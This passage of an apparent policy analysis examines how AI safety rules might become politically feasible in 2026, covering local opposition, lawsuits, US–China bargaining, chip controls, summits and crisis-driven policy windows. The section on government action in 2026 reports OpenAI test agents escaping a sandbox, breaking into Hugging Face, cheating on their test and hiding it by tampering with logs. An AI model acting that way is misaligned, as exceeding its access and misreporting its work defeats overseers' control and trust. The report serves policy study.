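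The score overstates national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already numerous and organised. It is still evidence that voters will act on AI.

Olson's theory explains the pattern well if the residents near a data centre are the small group with a lot at stake. A family whose electricity bill might rise by several hundred dollars a year has a reason to attend a meeting. So do its neighbours, who already know one another, and a few thousand signatures or votes can decide the matter. The risk of an AI catastrophe falls on everybody, so no town has a special reason to organise against it or could prevent it alone.

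This anger could help advocates of safety rules, but the two causes only partly overlap. A town that rejects a data centre sends it elsewhere and has no say over what runs on the chips. Computing power will become scarce enough to slow development only if many places refuse. A developer can often win local consent by paying for power lines and recycling its water, which would settle the residents' complaint without reducing the technical risk.

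### Going to court instead

Some of the groups that lobbied Congress have also gone to court. On 12 November, Public Citizen, one of the organisations behind September's letter to the Senate, joined other nonprofits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

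Going to court avoids most of the veto players, because one judge can issue an injunction without a committee vote, 60 senators or a president's signature. Plaintiffs also don't need to outspend anyone on advertising. Companies could now be sued both for allegedly agreeing to slow down and for refusing to stop.

The case faces serious obstacles, however. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice, and a future catastrophe isn't a loss of that kind. Judges may also hesitate to halt an industry while Congress is considering bills about it and a California statute sets out how developers are to proceed. An injunction would then have to survive appeals, which makes each higher court another veto player.

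Even an unsuccessful suit could be useful if it got far enough that companies had to hand over internal documents about risk. But a victory would stop only developers within an American court's reach, and the Chinese companies some months behind them could continue.

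## Bargaining between governments

The Chinese government could make its developers slow down, but it would want at least the same restraint from American companies in return. Any deal would have to succeed in three negotiations, one between the two governments and one inside each country.

The political scientist Robert Putnam described bargaining between governments as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At the first level, negotiators from each government work out a tentative agreement. At the second, each negotiator needs enough support at home to put it into effect, whether from a legislature, a ministry, the armed forces or a party leadership. A government's win-set is the set of international deals it could get accepted at home. A deal is possible only if it lies in both governments' win-sets.

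Foreign pressure can also enlarge a win-set. Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. Each policy had supporters at home who were too weak to win alone, and Putnam argues that the other country's demand enabled them to win.

### Three possible deals

Suppose the United States and China are considering three agreements. The numbers show how much each government would gain compared with no deal.

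| Agreement | Gain to the US | Gain to China |
|---|---|---|
| Both test frontier models before release and exchange results | 2 | 2 |
| Both limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and the US keeps its chip export controls | 7 | 3 |
| Both limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and the US eases its chip export controls | 3 | 7 |

Both governments prefer either speed limit to the testing deal, so if neither faces any opposition at home they will argue only about chips. Opposition at home changes the result:

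| Who refuses what | Best deal left | Gain to the US | Gain to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress refuses to ease the controls | Speed limit, controls kept | 7 | 3 |
| Chinese officials refuse a limit while the controls remain | Speed limit, controls eased | 3 | 7 |
| Both of these | Testing | 2 | 2 |
| Both, and Chinese officials also refuse to exchange test results | None | 0 | 0 |

A stubborn Congress helps the American negotiator, who can truthfully say that she would like to offer more but Congress wouldn't approve it. Putnam took this point from the economist Thomas Schelling. The argument works only if the other side is flexible. If both governments have narrow win-sets, each ends up worse off than it would have been under the speed limit it liked less.

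A government might therefore be tempted to tie its own hands, for example by encouraging its legislature to forbid concessions. Suppose that when neither side has done so, each is equally likely to get its favourite deal, for an average of 5. If the chance that the rival has tied its hands is *p*, tying one's own is worth 7(1 − *p*) + 2*p* and staying flexible is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p*. Tying is better only if *p* is below two thirds. This is the game of chicken again, except that when both governments tie their hands, they lose the better deals instead of crashing.

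Putnam also distinguishes voluntary from involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it breaks a promise because it gains from cheating. It defects involuntarily when it cannot get its promise accepted at home, as happened when Woodrow Wilson helped design the League of Nations and the Senate then kept the United States out of it. Inspectors and sanctions deter voluntary defection but do little about involuntary defection.

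### What each government could get accepted

An American president can make many international commitments alone, so Donald Trump's consent mattered most for a modest deal in 2026. But the next president can drop those commitments. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, which would require support from both parties, and a lasting limit on private companies would probably need a law as well.

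In public, Trump refused to slow down on AI. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Earlier that month he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

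In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't match. Trump may have meant what he said and not considered a hotline a restriction. He may also have wanted to seem hard to please, which under Putnam's theory helps a negotiator facing a flexible rival.

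China's win-set is harder to observe because nobody there votes publicly on whether to accept a deal. Xi has no opposition party to persuade, but he depends on security officials who guard secrets, ministries that want growth and companies that want chips. Chatham House's judgement that China cannot accept outside access to model weights concerns this second, domestic level.

Chinese views may be shifting. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Party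 officials who want to argue for limits can now cite Qiushi. But the essay does not commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind in AI has a good reason to publicise the dangers of racing ahead.

Chinese analysts also have reasons to doubt American companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. A Chinese official who suspects a commercial motive will not concede much in exchange for American restraint.

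### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, had alleged in the weeks before that Chinese entities were trying to steal frontier AI on an industrial scale. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the meeting and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

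At the September summit in Washington, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these commitments together as the seventh of the eight outcomes.

Neither commitment restrains anyone. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how easily two governments can give different accounts of what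 they agreed.

The channel could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt call might keep Chinese officers from mistaking this for an attack by the US government. Each side would benefit from receiving such a call, and usually from making one, so the two governments would need little trust to use the channel. But a government might hesitate to report an accident that revealed what its best models could do.

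The leaders went a little further in their spoken remarks in Shenzhen on 19 November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence but did not go into what it meant. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI under human control. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

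The most specific result came from Bessent in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of it: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. If an officer ordered an attack and the drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version but probably break the first.

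No written statement released after the talks contains Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, as *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) points out. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In November 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. It was narrower, but officials in later governments can quote it. Trump and Xi have another chance to put their agreement in writing in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

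### Are chip controls leverage or an obstacle?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 the best chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Many of these companies also rented computing power abroad. A new American rule restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

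The American case for controls starts from Amodei's point that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Anthropic argued in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading the controls and copying American models. Anthropic also expected such a lead to help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Controls might then allow US companies to slow down even if China signed no agreement.

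Chip controls are also something to trade. Roytburg describes looser controls as one of Xi's main requests in September, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* had noted in May that the Chinese government wanted to prevent new ones. The new rule may have made a concession more valuable. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips.

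Critics see the same policy as a way to keep China and its partners behind. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's representative warned against using safety measures as "instruments of denial of technology". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises both the controls and the belief behind them, which is that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. If Chinese leaders think the United States wants to keep them behind forever, they will suspect that a speed limit has the same purpose.

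Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would weaken the controls over time. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own supply, although he thought China was probably many years behind. Offering to sell it more H200s would therefore give the United States little leverage, but offering better chips or access to rented computing power might give it more.

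Tightening the controls can make a deal with China more or less likely. Suppose China values an easing of the controls at 6 and the loss from accepting a speed limit at 4. It gains from the trade only if it thinks the chance that the easing will last is above 4/6, or 67%. If a new restriction raises the value of easing to 8, the required chance falls to 50%. But if the same restriction also reduces China's confidence that the easing will last from 70% to 45%, China will still reject the deal. Congress also affects that confidence, because a president cannot credibly offer to lift controls that a statute requires. The Washington Sun reported in December that legislators were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill.

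Chip controls are both leverage and an obstacle, and in late 2026 they seem to have been mostly an obstacle. To use them as leverage, the United States would have to tell China how it could get them eased. Bessent spoke of Trump's "very firm line" and of keeping America's lead, but named no step on AI safety that would earn China better chips.

The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, adds to the mistrust. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). One American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed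 the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

How much the United States can safely restrain AI development depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models. If they rely on it heavily, an American slowdown will also slow them to some extent, because there will be fewer new models to copy. But they could also use an American pause to catch up with the models already on sale. China might agree to crack down on distillation in exchange for access to chips, but US officials would have to believe that the Chinese government could control what its companies do through anonymous accounts abroad.

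### Four levels of agreement between states

The last step of Amodei's September plan was coordination with authoritarian governments. He distinguishes four levels of agreement, from narrow bans to full pacing, which differ greatly in what they require of a government.

| Level | Trust | Inspection | Lost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bans, such as on using AI to make biological weapons | Low, since both sides want the ban anyway | Little, mostly by each government at home | Almost none |
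| Testing before release | Moderate, since each side must believe the other's results | Shared test methods and some access to finished models | A delay of weeks or months, and some secrets |
| A limit on the speed of self-improvement | High, since cheating could be quick and decisive | Checks on how companies use their chips and models in research | The leader's fastest source of progress |
| Full pacing | Very high | Checks on all large training runs and much of the research | Much of what each side hoped to gain by racing |

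Even the first level can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easier to keep in one respect, because it would be aimed largely at terrorists and criminals, and a government that stops them protects its own citizens whatever other governments do.

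Testing before release requires each side to reveal something about its models, but not to hand over their weights. The governments could begin by developing joint test methods, which each would apply to its own companies. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the new dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. That would be a reasonable step toward the third level, since officials could work on the verification tools before anyone had agreed to a limit.

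At the third level, a leader starts to risk its lead. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and slow to two thirds of the Chinese pace, while China does not slow down. The gap shrinks by a third of a month every month and closes after 27 months. It would close after 18 months at half the Chinese pace, and after nine months under a complete halt. A moderate limit would therefore give the US government more time than a complete halt to discover that China was not complying.

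These figures assume steady progress. If the follower began to improve itself faster and faster, the gap would close sooner. That possibility makes the third level valuable but also difficult to trust.

Full pacing covers progress from every source, including bigger training runs and human research. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is even more demanding, but it would preserve access to current, safe AI. That access matters for domestic approval, because hospitals and businesses that already use AI would lose less.

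Amodei told the Security Council that governments should start with small agreements that every country could accept, then build systems for checking one another's promises, and then create a global alert system. Starting small lets governments find out whether the other side keeps its word. This would be more limited evidence than it seems, because a government that honours a ban requiring no sacrifice might still break a limit that would make it lose the lead.

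### What middle powers want and can offer

A middle power is a state with diplomatic or economic weight but no leading frontier developer. Most such states want access to chips and models, a share of the profits and some say in decisions that affect them. Chatham House finds that anxiety about access has made them less interested in strict rules. A country that hopes to buy American chips has little reason to annoy the US government by demanding a treaty.

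Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that middle powers know and care less about AI than the governments they want to constrain, and have no leverage over them. The great powers may also suspect that any rules the middle powers propose are a trick to help them catch up. His evidence includes the Biden administration's plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to American chips. He thinks governments that understood the stakes would have fought much harder over their place in it.

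He overstates how little leverage they have. Several middle powers control things that a US–China deal would need:

- The Netherlands is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, and South Korea to two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory.
- Britain has a government institute that tests frontier models, so it could help to design tests that neither great power controls.
- Gulf states offer land, energy and money for data centres. They could refuse to host a developer that was trying to escape a limit.
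- Switzerland, Qatar and India, which Leicht himself lists among the traditional negotiating powers, could provide neutral ground.

Countries that depend on the United States for defence and computing power would lose a lot by using this leverage against it, so they are more likely to use that leverage to support a deal that both great powers already want. The US government has been organising suppliers around its own interests. Chatham House describes the American-led Pax Silica as a coalition based on secure supply chains and economic advantage, with little reference to shared democratic values.

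China is competing for the same countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 members, including Pakistan but no major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Developing countries would find a safety agreement much more attractive if it came with open-weight models and computing power than if it only restricted what they could build.

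### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain tried to lead international talks on AI safety by inviting governments and companies to Bletchley Park in 2023. Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | Notable refusals | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None | Severe risks from frontier AI |
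| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Risk thresholds and safety testing |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The US and Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, China and Britain | No leading AI power | Access, growth and voluntary cooperation |

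None of these statements is binding. The Bletchley declaration recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The New Delhi statement, which far more governments signed, shifted the emphasis to spreading AI's benefits.

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement, and better drafting would not have won over both. Vice-President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement didn't deal adequately with global governance and national security. Stronger wording on those issues might have won over Britain, but it would have made an American signature even less likely. Leicht writes that the summit series failed to produce permanent institutions because more participants began to care about AI and stopped accepting Britain's focus on safety.

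The summits led to some practical work. At Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Several governments also set up institutes to test AI models and began to share methods.

The UN has a wider membership and even less power over developers. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss it. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Chatham House credits such bodies with signalling a willingness to talk, but points out that the UN cannot override governments and that its search for consensus tends to produce weak texts.

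The panel could still help with the disagreement over facts. Chinese officials and American senators will not rely on reports from each other's countries. Both might accept the panel's findings, although the American vote against its members is a bad start.

### Can a treaty come before a crisis?

Chatham House concludes that binding international coordination is difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions, and that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Leicht agrees for two main reasons. The United States needs little from other countries on AI because it can regulate its own companies whenever it wants, and governments change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. An agreement that starts with deepfakes and jobs may collapse when heads of government discover that AI is a military matter.

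The first reason is weaker now than when he wrote. In September Bessent asked China for notice of incidents, and in November he complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer networks. American law cannot make China show restraint or give warnings. The second reason has held up better, since developments over one summer moved AI from the margins of US–China diplomacy to the top of a summit agenda.

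Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that might survive such changes of mind. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments would have to agree in advance only on what to do if the audits find that AI is dangerous, even if they disagree about whether it soon will be.

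The condition makes a large difference to a sceptical government. Suppose a pause costs it 20 and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. If it puts the chance of real danger at *π*, an immediate pause is worthwhile only when

100*π* > 20, or *π* > 20%.

Under a conditional treaty with perfect tests, the government pays for the pause only if the danger is real. With audits that cost 1, signing is worthwhile when

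80*π* > 1, or *π* > 1.25%.

Real tests make mistakes, which raises the threshold. It is 3.7% if the tests give a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is no danger, and 7.1% if they also miss half of the real dangers. A government that considers catastrophe unlikely could still rationally sign such a treaty while rejecting a pause today.

The condition doesn't remove the problem of access, because auditors have to see the models and both governments currently guard them closely. The US government would also have to accept that an international network could stop an American company, which is hard to imagine under a president who denounces globalist schemes. If each institute audited only its own country's developers, both governments might sign, but neither would have much reason to believe the other's results.

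Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the two leaders met in Washington, adds in its headline, "Don't count them out either." That seems a fairer reading of 2026 than calling cooperation impossible, because the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel within a few months while their leaders were openly competing for supremacy. Analysts interviewed by ABC News likewise thought modest steps could lead to deeper ties, though they considered substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Putting the military understanding in writing would be a modest next step, since both governments already claim to support it and neither would lose its place in the race.

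## Timing: slow institutions, fast technology and crises

A bill that has no chance of passing may pass easily after an accident or an election, then lose its chance again within months. Political feasibility therefore depends on when supporters try as well as on whose consent they need. Perry and Uuk (2019) argued that researchers should study the policymaking process because it limits which AI policies a state can adopt. Timing is especially difficult for AI because governments usually take years to agree on binding rules, while developers release new frontier models every few months.

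### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how a blocked measure suddenly becomes possible, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams of activity that run largely independently:

- **Problems:** conditions that officials have come to see as needing action.
- **Policies:** proposals that specialists have worked out. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest are technically viable and easy to implement.
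- **Politics:** elections, pressure from interest groups and changes in the public mood.

A policy window is a short period when a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics coincide, so that a government can adopt a measure that was blocked before. Specialists often have to write the proposal before anyone in power wants it, because attention may move to another problem before they could write one from scratch.

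Suppose that the three conditions each hold 30% of the time, independently of one another. All three then hold 2.7% of the time, or about ten days a year. If a good proposal is always ready, the figure rises to 9%, or about 33 days. The conditions aren't independent in practice, because one accident can change both officials' priorities and the public mood, but someone still has to have written the bill beforehand.

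### How long laws and treaties take

| Measure | Starting point | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl explosion, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Conference opened, November 1921 | August 1923 | 1 year 9 months |
| California's SB 53 | Its predecessor, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
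| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl explosion, April 1986 | October 1996 | 10 years 6 months |
| Iran nuclear deal | Secret sites exposed, August 2002 | January 2016 | 13 years 5 months |

Frontier AI can change considerably in a few months. Axios lists three disclosures between 7 April and 21 July 2026. Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It then disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. In July, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a test environment.

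The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Leicht, the act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. When AI became important to economic policy and security, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers and reopened compromises the advisers had reached, and the act almost failed.

The American bills of December 2026 have a similar timing problem. Hashim and colleagues note that most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators on 30 September that frontier developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents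 After OpenAI Hack*). For the delayed measures to start before those two years are up, the bill would have to become law by the end of March 2027.

### Agreements that follow events

Leicht doubts that governments will agree on general AI rules in advance, so he expects narrow agreements in response to particular events. He thinks heads of government will often settle these agreements in crisis meetings with hastily assembled advisers. Possible triggers include a severe cyberattack or engineered pathogen, the spread of powerful AI to rogue actors, an arms race that becomes too burdensome for its leaders, and mass migration after economic disruption.

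His example of a costly race is the naval arms race that ended with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. He says it continued for four years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The record supports his point about speed, since the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping dozens of large warships on the first day of the conference, and five powers signed within three months. But no disaster came just before the treaty, so it is better evidence that governments respond to mounting costs than that they respond to shocks.

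Japan announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. While in force, they capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed by building cruisers instead. A cap on large AI training runs could similarly push developers towards smaller and more efficient ones.

Leicht's other main case is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won the support of China and Russia. He admits that it did not last, and the United States left it in May 2018, less than three years after the signing. The negotiations were also slow. Iran and six powers took 20 months to get from an interim agreement to the final one, which came more than a decade after the secret sites were exposed. Iran had no nuclear weapon, so the deal was partly preventive, as Leicht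 acknowledges.

Chatham House similarly argues from Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes, making it possible to govern risks that experts have long understood. The early response to Chernobyl fits this argument well. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping countries respond to one. The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. But states didn't adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

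After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, G20 leaders met within two months. The United States passed its main reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010. That December the Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors founded in 1974, published tougher capital standards, to be phased in from 2013. In both crises governments quickly agreed to talk or share information, but substantive safety rules took years, even with an established international body to draft them.

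### What the American government did in 2026

The disclosure about Mythos on 7 April led to a presidential order in eight weeks. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May, but the administration withdrew it when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony. The change reportedly followed calls to Trump from David Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

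The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the version the president signed on 2 June, gave agencies 30 days to better defend government networks and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. It gave them 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models the order covers. Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence.

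Ten days later, in a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5 without a licence. An American official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

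Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. Late in June they let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June they withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

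The voluntary testing scheme survived, but outsiders could not examine it. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, officials discussed it with companies on 4 August, showed the details only to them and exempted open-weight models for the time being. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Three months after the June letter, the government had dropped its only binding control on frontier models and still had no public rule to replace it.

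OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July was the most serious of the three. Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

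Congress took seven weeks to get from the disclosure to a serious attempt at a bill, and less than three more to give up until after the midterms:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 August | A House panel asks Sam Altman for a briefing (Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026)) |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI becomes public (Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*) |
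| 10 September | Senators hope to introduce a bipartisan bill within about a week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) |
| 15 September | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) |
| 16 September | The window before the midterms is "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) |
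| 29 September | The bipartisan talks are at a standstill (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) |

In Kingdon's terms, the senators had a recognised problem and some political support, but no agreed proposal. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon's framework suits situations in which people can think about one problem in several ways. The Senate hearing on 30 September was a good example. Hawley treated the break-in as a matter of liability. Joni Ernst worried that China would not pause if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let rogue agents run free.

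The White House again moved faster than Congress. By the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had accepted a four-point plan of internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the plan as self-regulation. The incident channel between the US and China dates from the same month. Like the first Chernobyl convention, it is for notifying others of an accident, but it lacks the convention's legal force.

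These events support Leicht's prediction that rules will be narrow and reactive more than they support Chatham House's claim about weaker vetoes. Industry figures could still get an order cut back six weeks after the Mythos disclosure, and the Senate's disagreements outlasted the shock of the break-in. Neither incident killed anyone, so they are only a weak test of what governments would do after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

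### Why waiting for a crisis is dangerous

The first AI crisis large enough to change the law could also be too severe to recover from. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and told the senators that they might not be so lucky next time. Warnings help only if people hear about them, and Senator Andy Kim was concerned that many incidents may never become public.

Repetition may make each warning less effective. Leicht thinks a wake-up call becomes less likely to change policy as officials get used to AI progress. Suppose one serious incident in ten is irreversible and the other nine are warnings. The table gives the chance that adequate rules arrive before the irreversible incident.

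| Chance that the first warning produces adequate rules | Later warnings are just as effective | Each warning is half as effective as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 29% |
| 50% | 82% | 61% |

If attention fades from one incident to the next, a proposal is most likely to succeed after the first few, so having one ready early matters more. In 2026, attention seems to have grown instead. July's break-in drew a wider response than April's disclosure, and December's bills were stronger than the summer's. But the break-in was also a worse event, and a run of similar break-ins might have less effect.

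Governments can also make poor rules when they hurry. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because its negotiators sidelined expert advice to satisfy a public that wanted to punish Germany. The June letter to Anthropic is a much smaller example. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the restriction unprecedented and objects that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Other developers couldn't tell which weakness to fix, or whether Anthropic had been singled out after its earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

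The letter did little lasting damage, because the department could withdraw it as quickly as it had sent it. A hasty statute is much harder to undo. Legislators could reduce that danger by making emergency measures expire after, say, a year unless they vote to renew them.

### Preparing before the window opens

Leicht's main remedy is to prepare workable proposals and keep them "in the drawer". They should be narrow, use the language of the officials who will handle them, and be modular, so that a late-night crisis meeting can adopt some parts without the rest. The IAEA's guidelines served this purpose after Chernobyl. For AI, specialists could draft separate texts on reporting incidents, isolating agents during tests and shutting down a runaway system. If senators had already agreed on even one of these by July, they would have had some eight weeks to pass it before the opportunity ended.

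State laws can serve as prepared proposals too. As 高 reports, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants similar laws in California, New York, Illinois and other states to create a standard that Congress could adopt nationally. Legislators would at least know that companies can comply with it. But the easiest text to adopt may be weak, and passing it could leave too little pressure to pass anything stronger.

Conditional commitments, such as the audit-based treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, set the response to a test result in advance, so nobody has to assemble a new majority when the result comes in. A company can also make such a commitment alone, for example to add safeguards or halt deployment if a model proves to have a certain dangerous ability.

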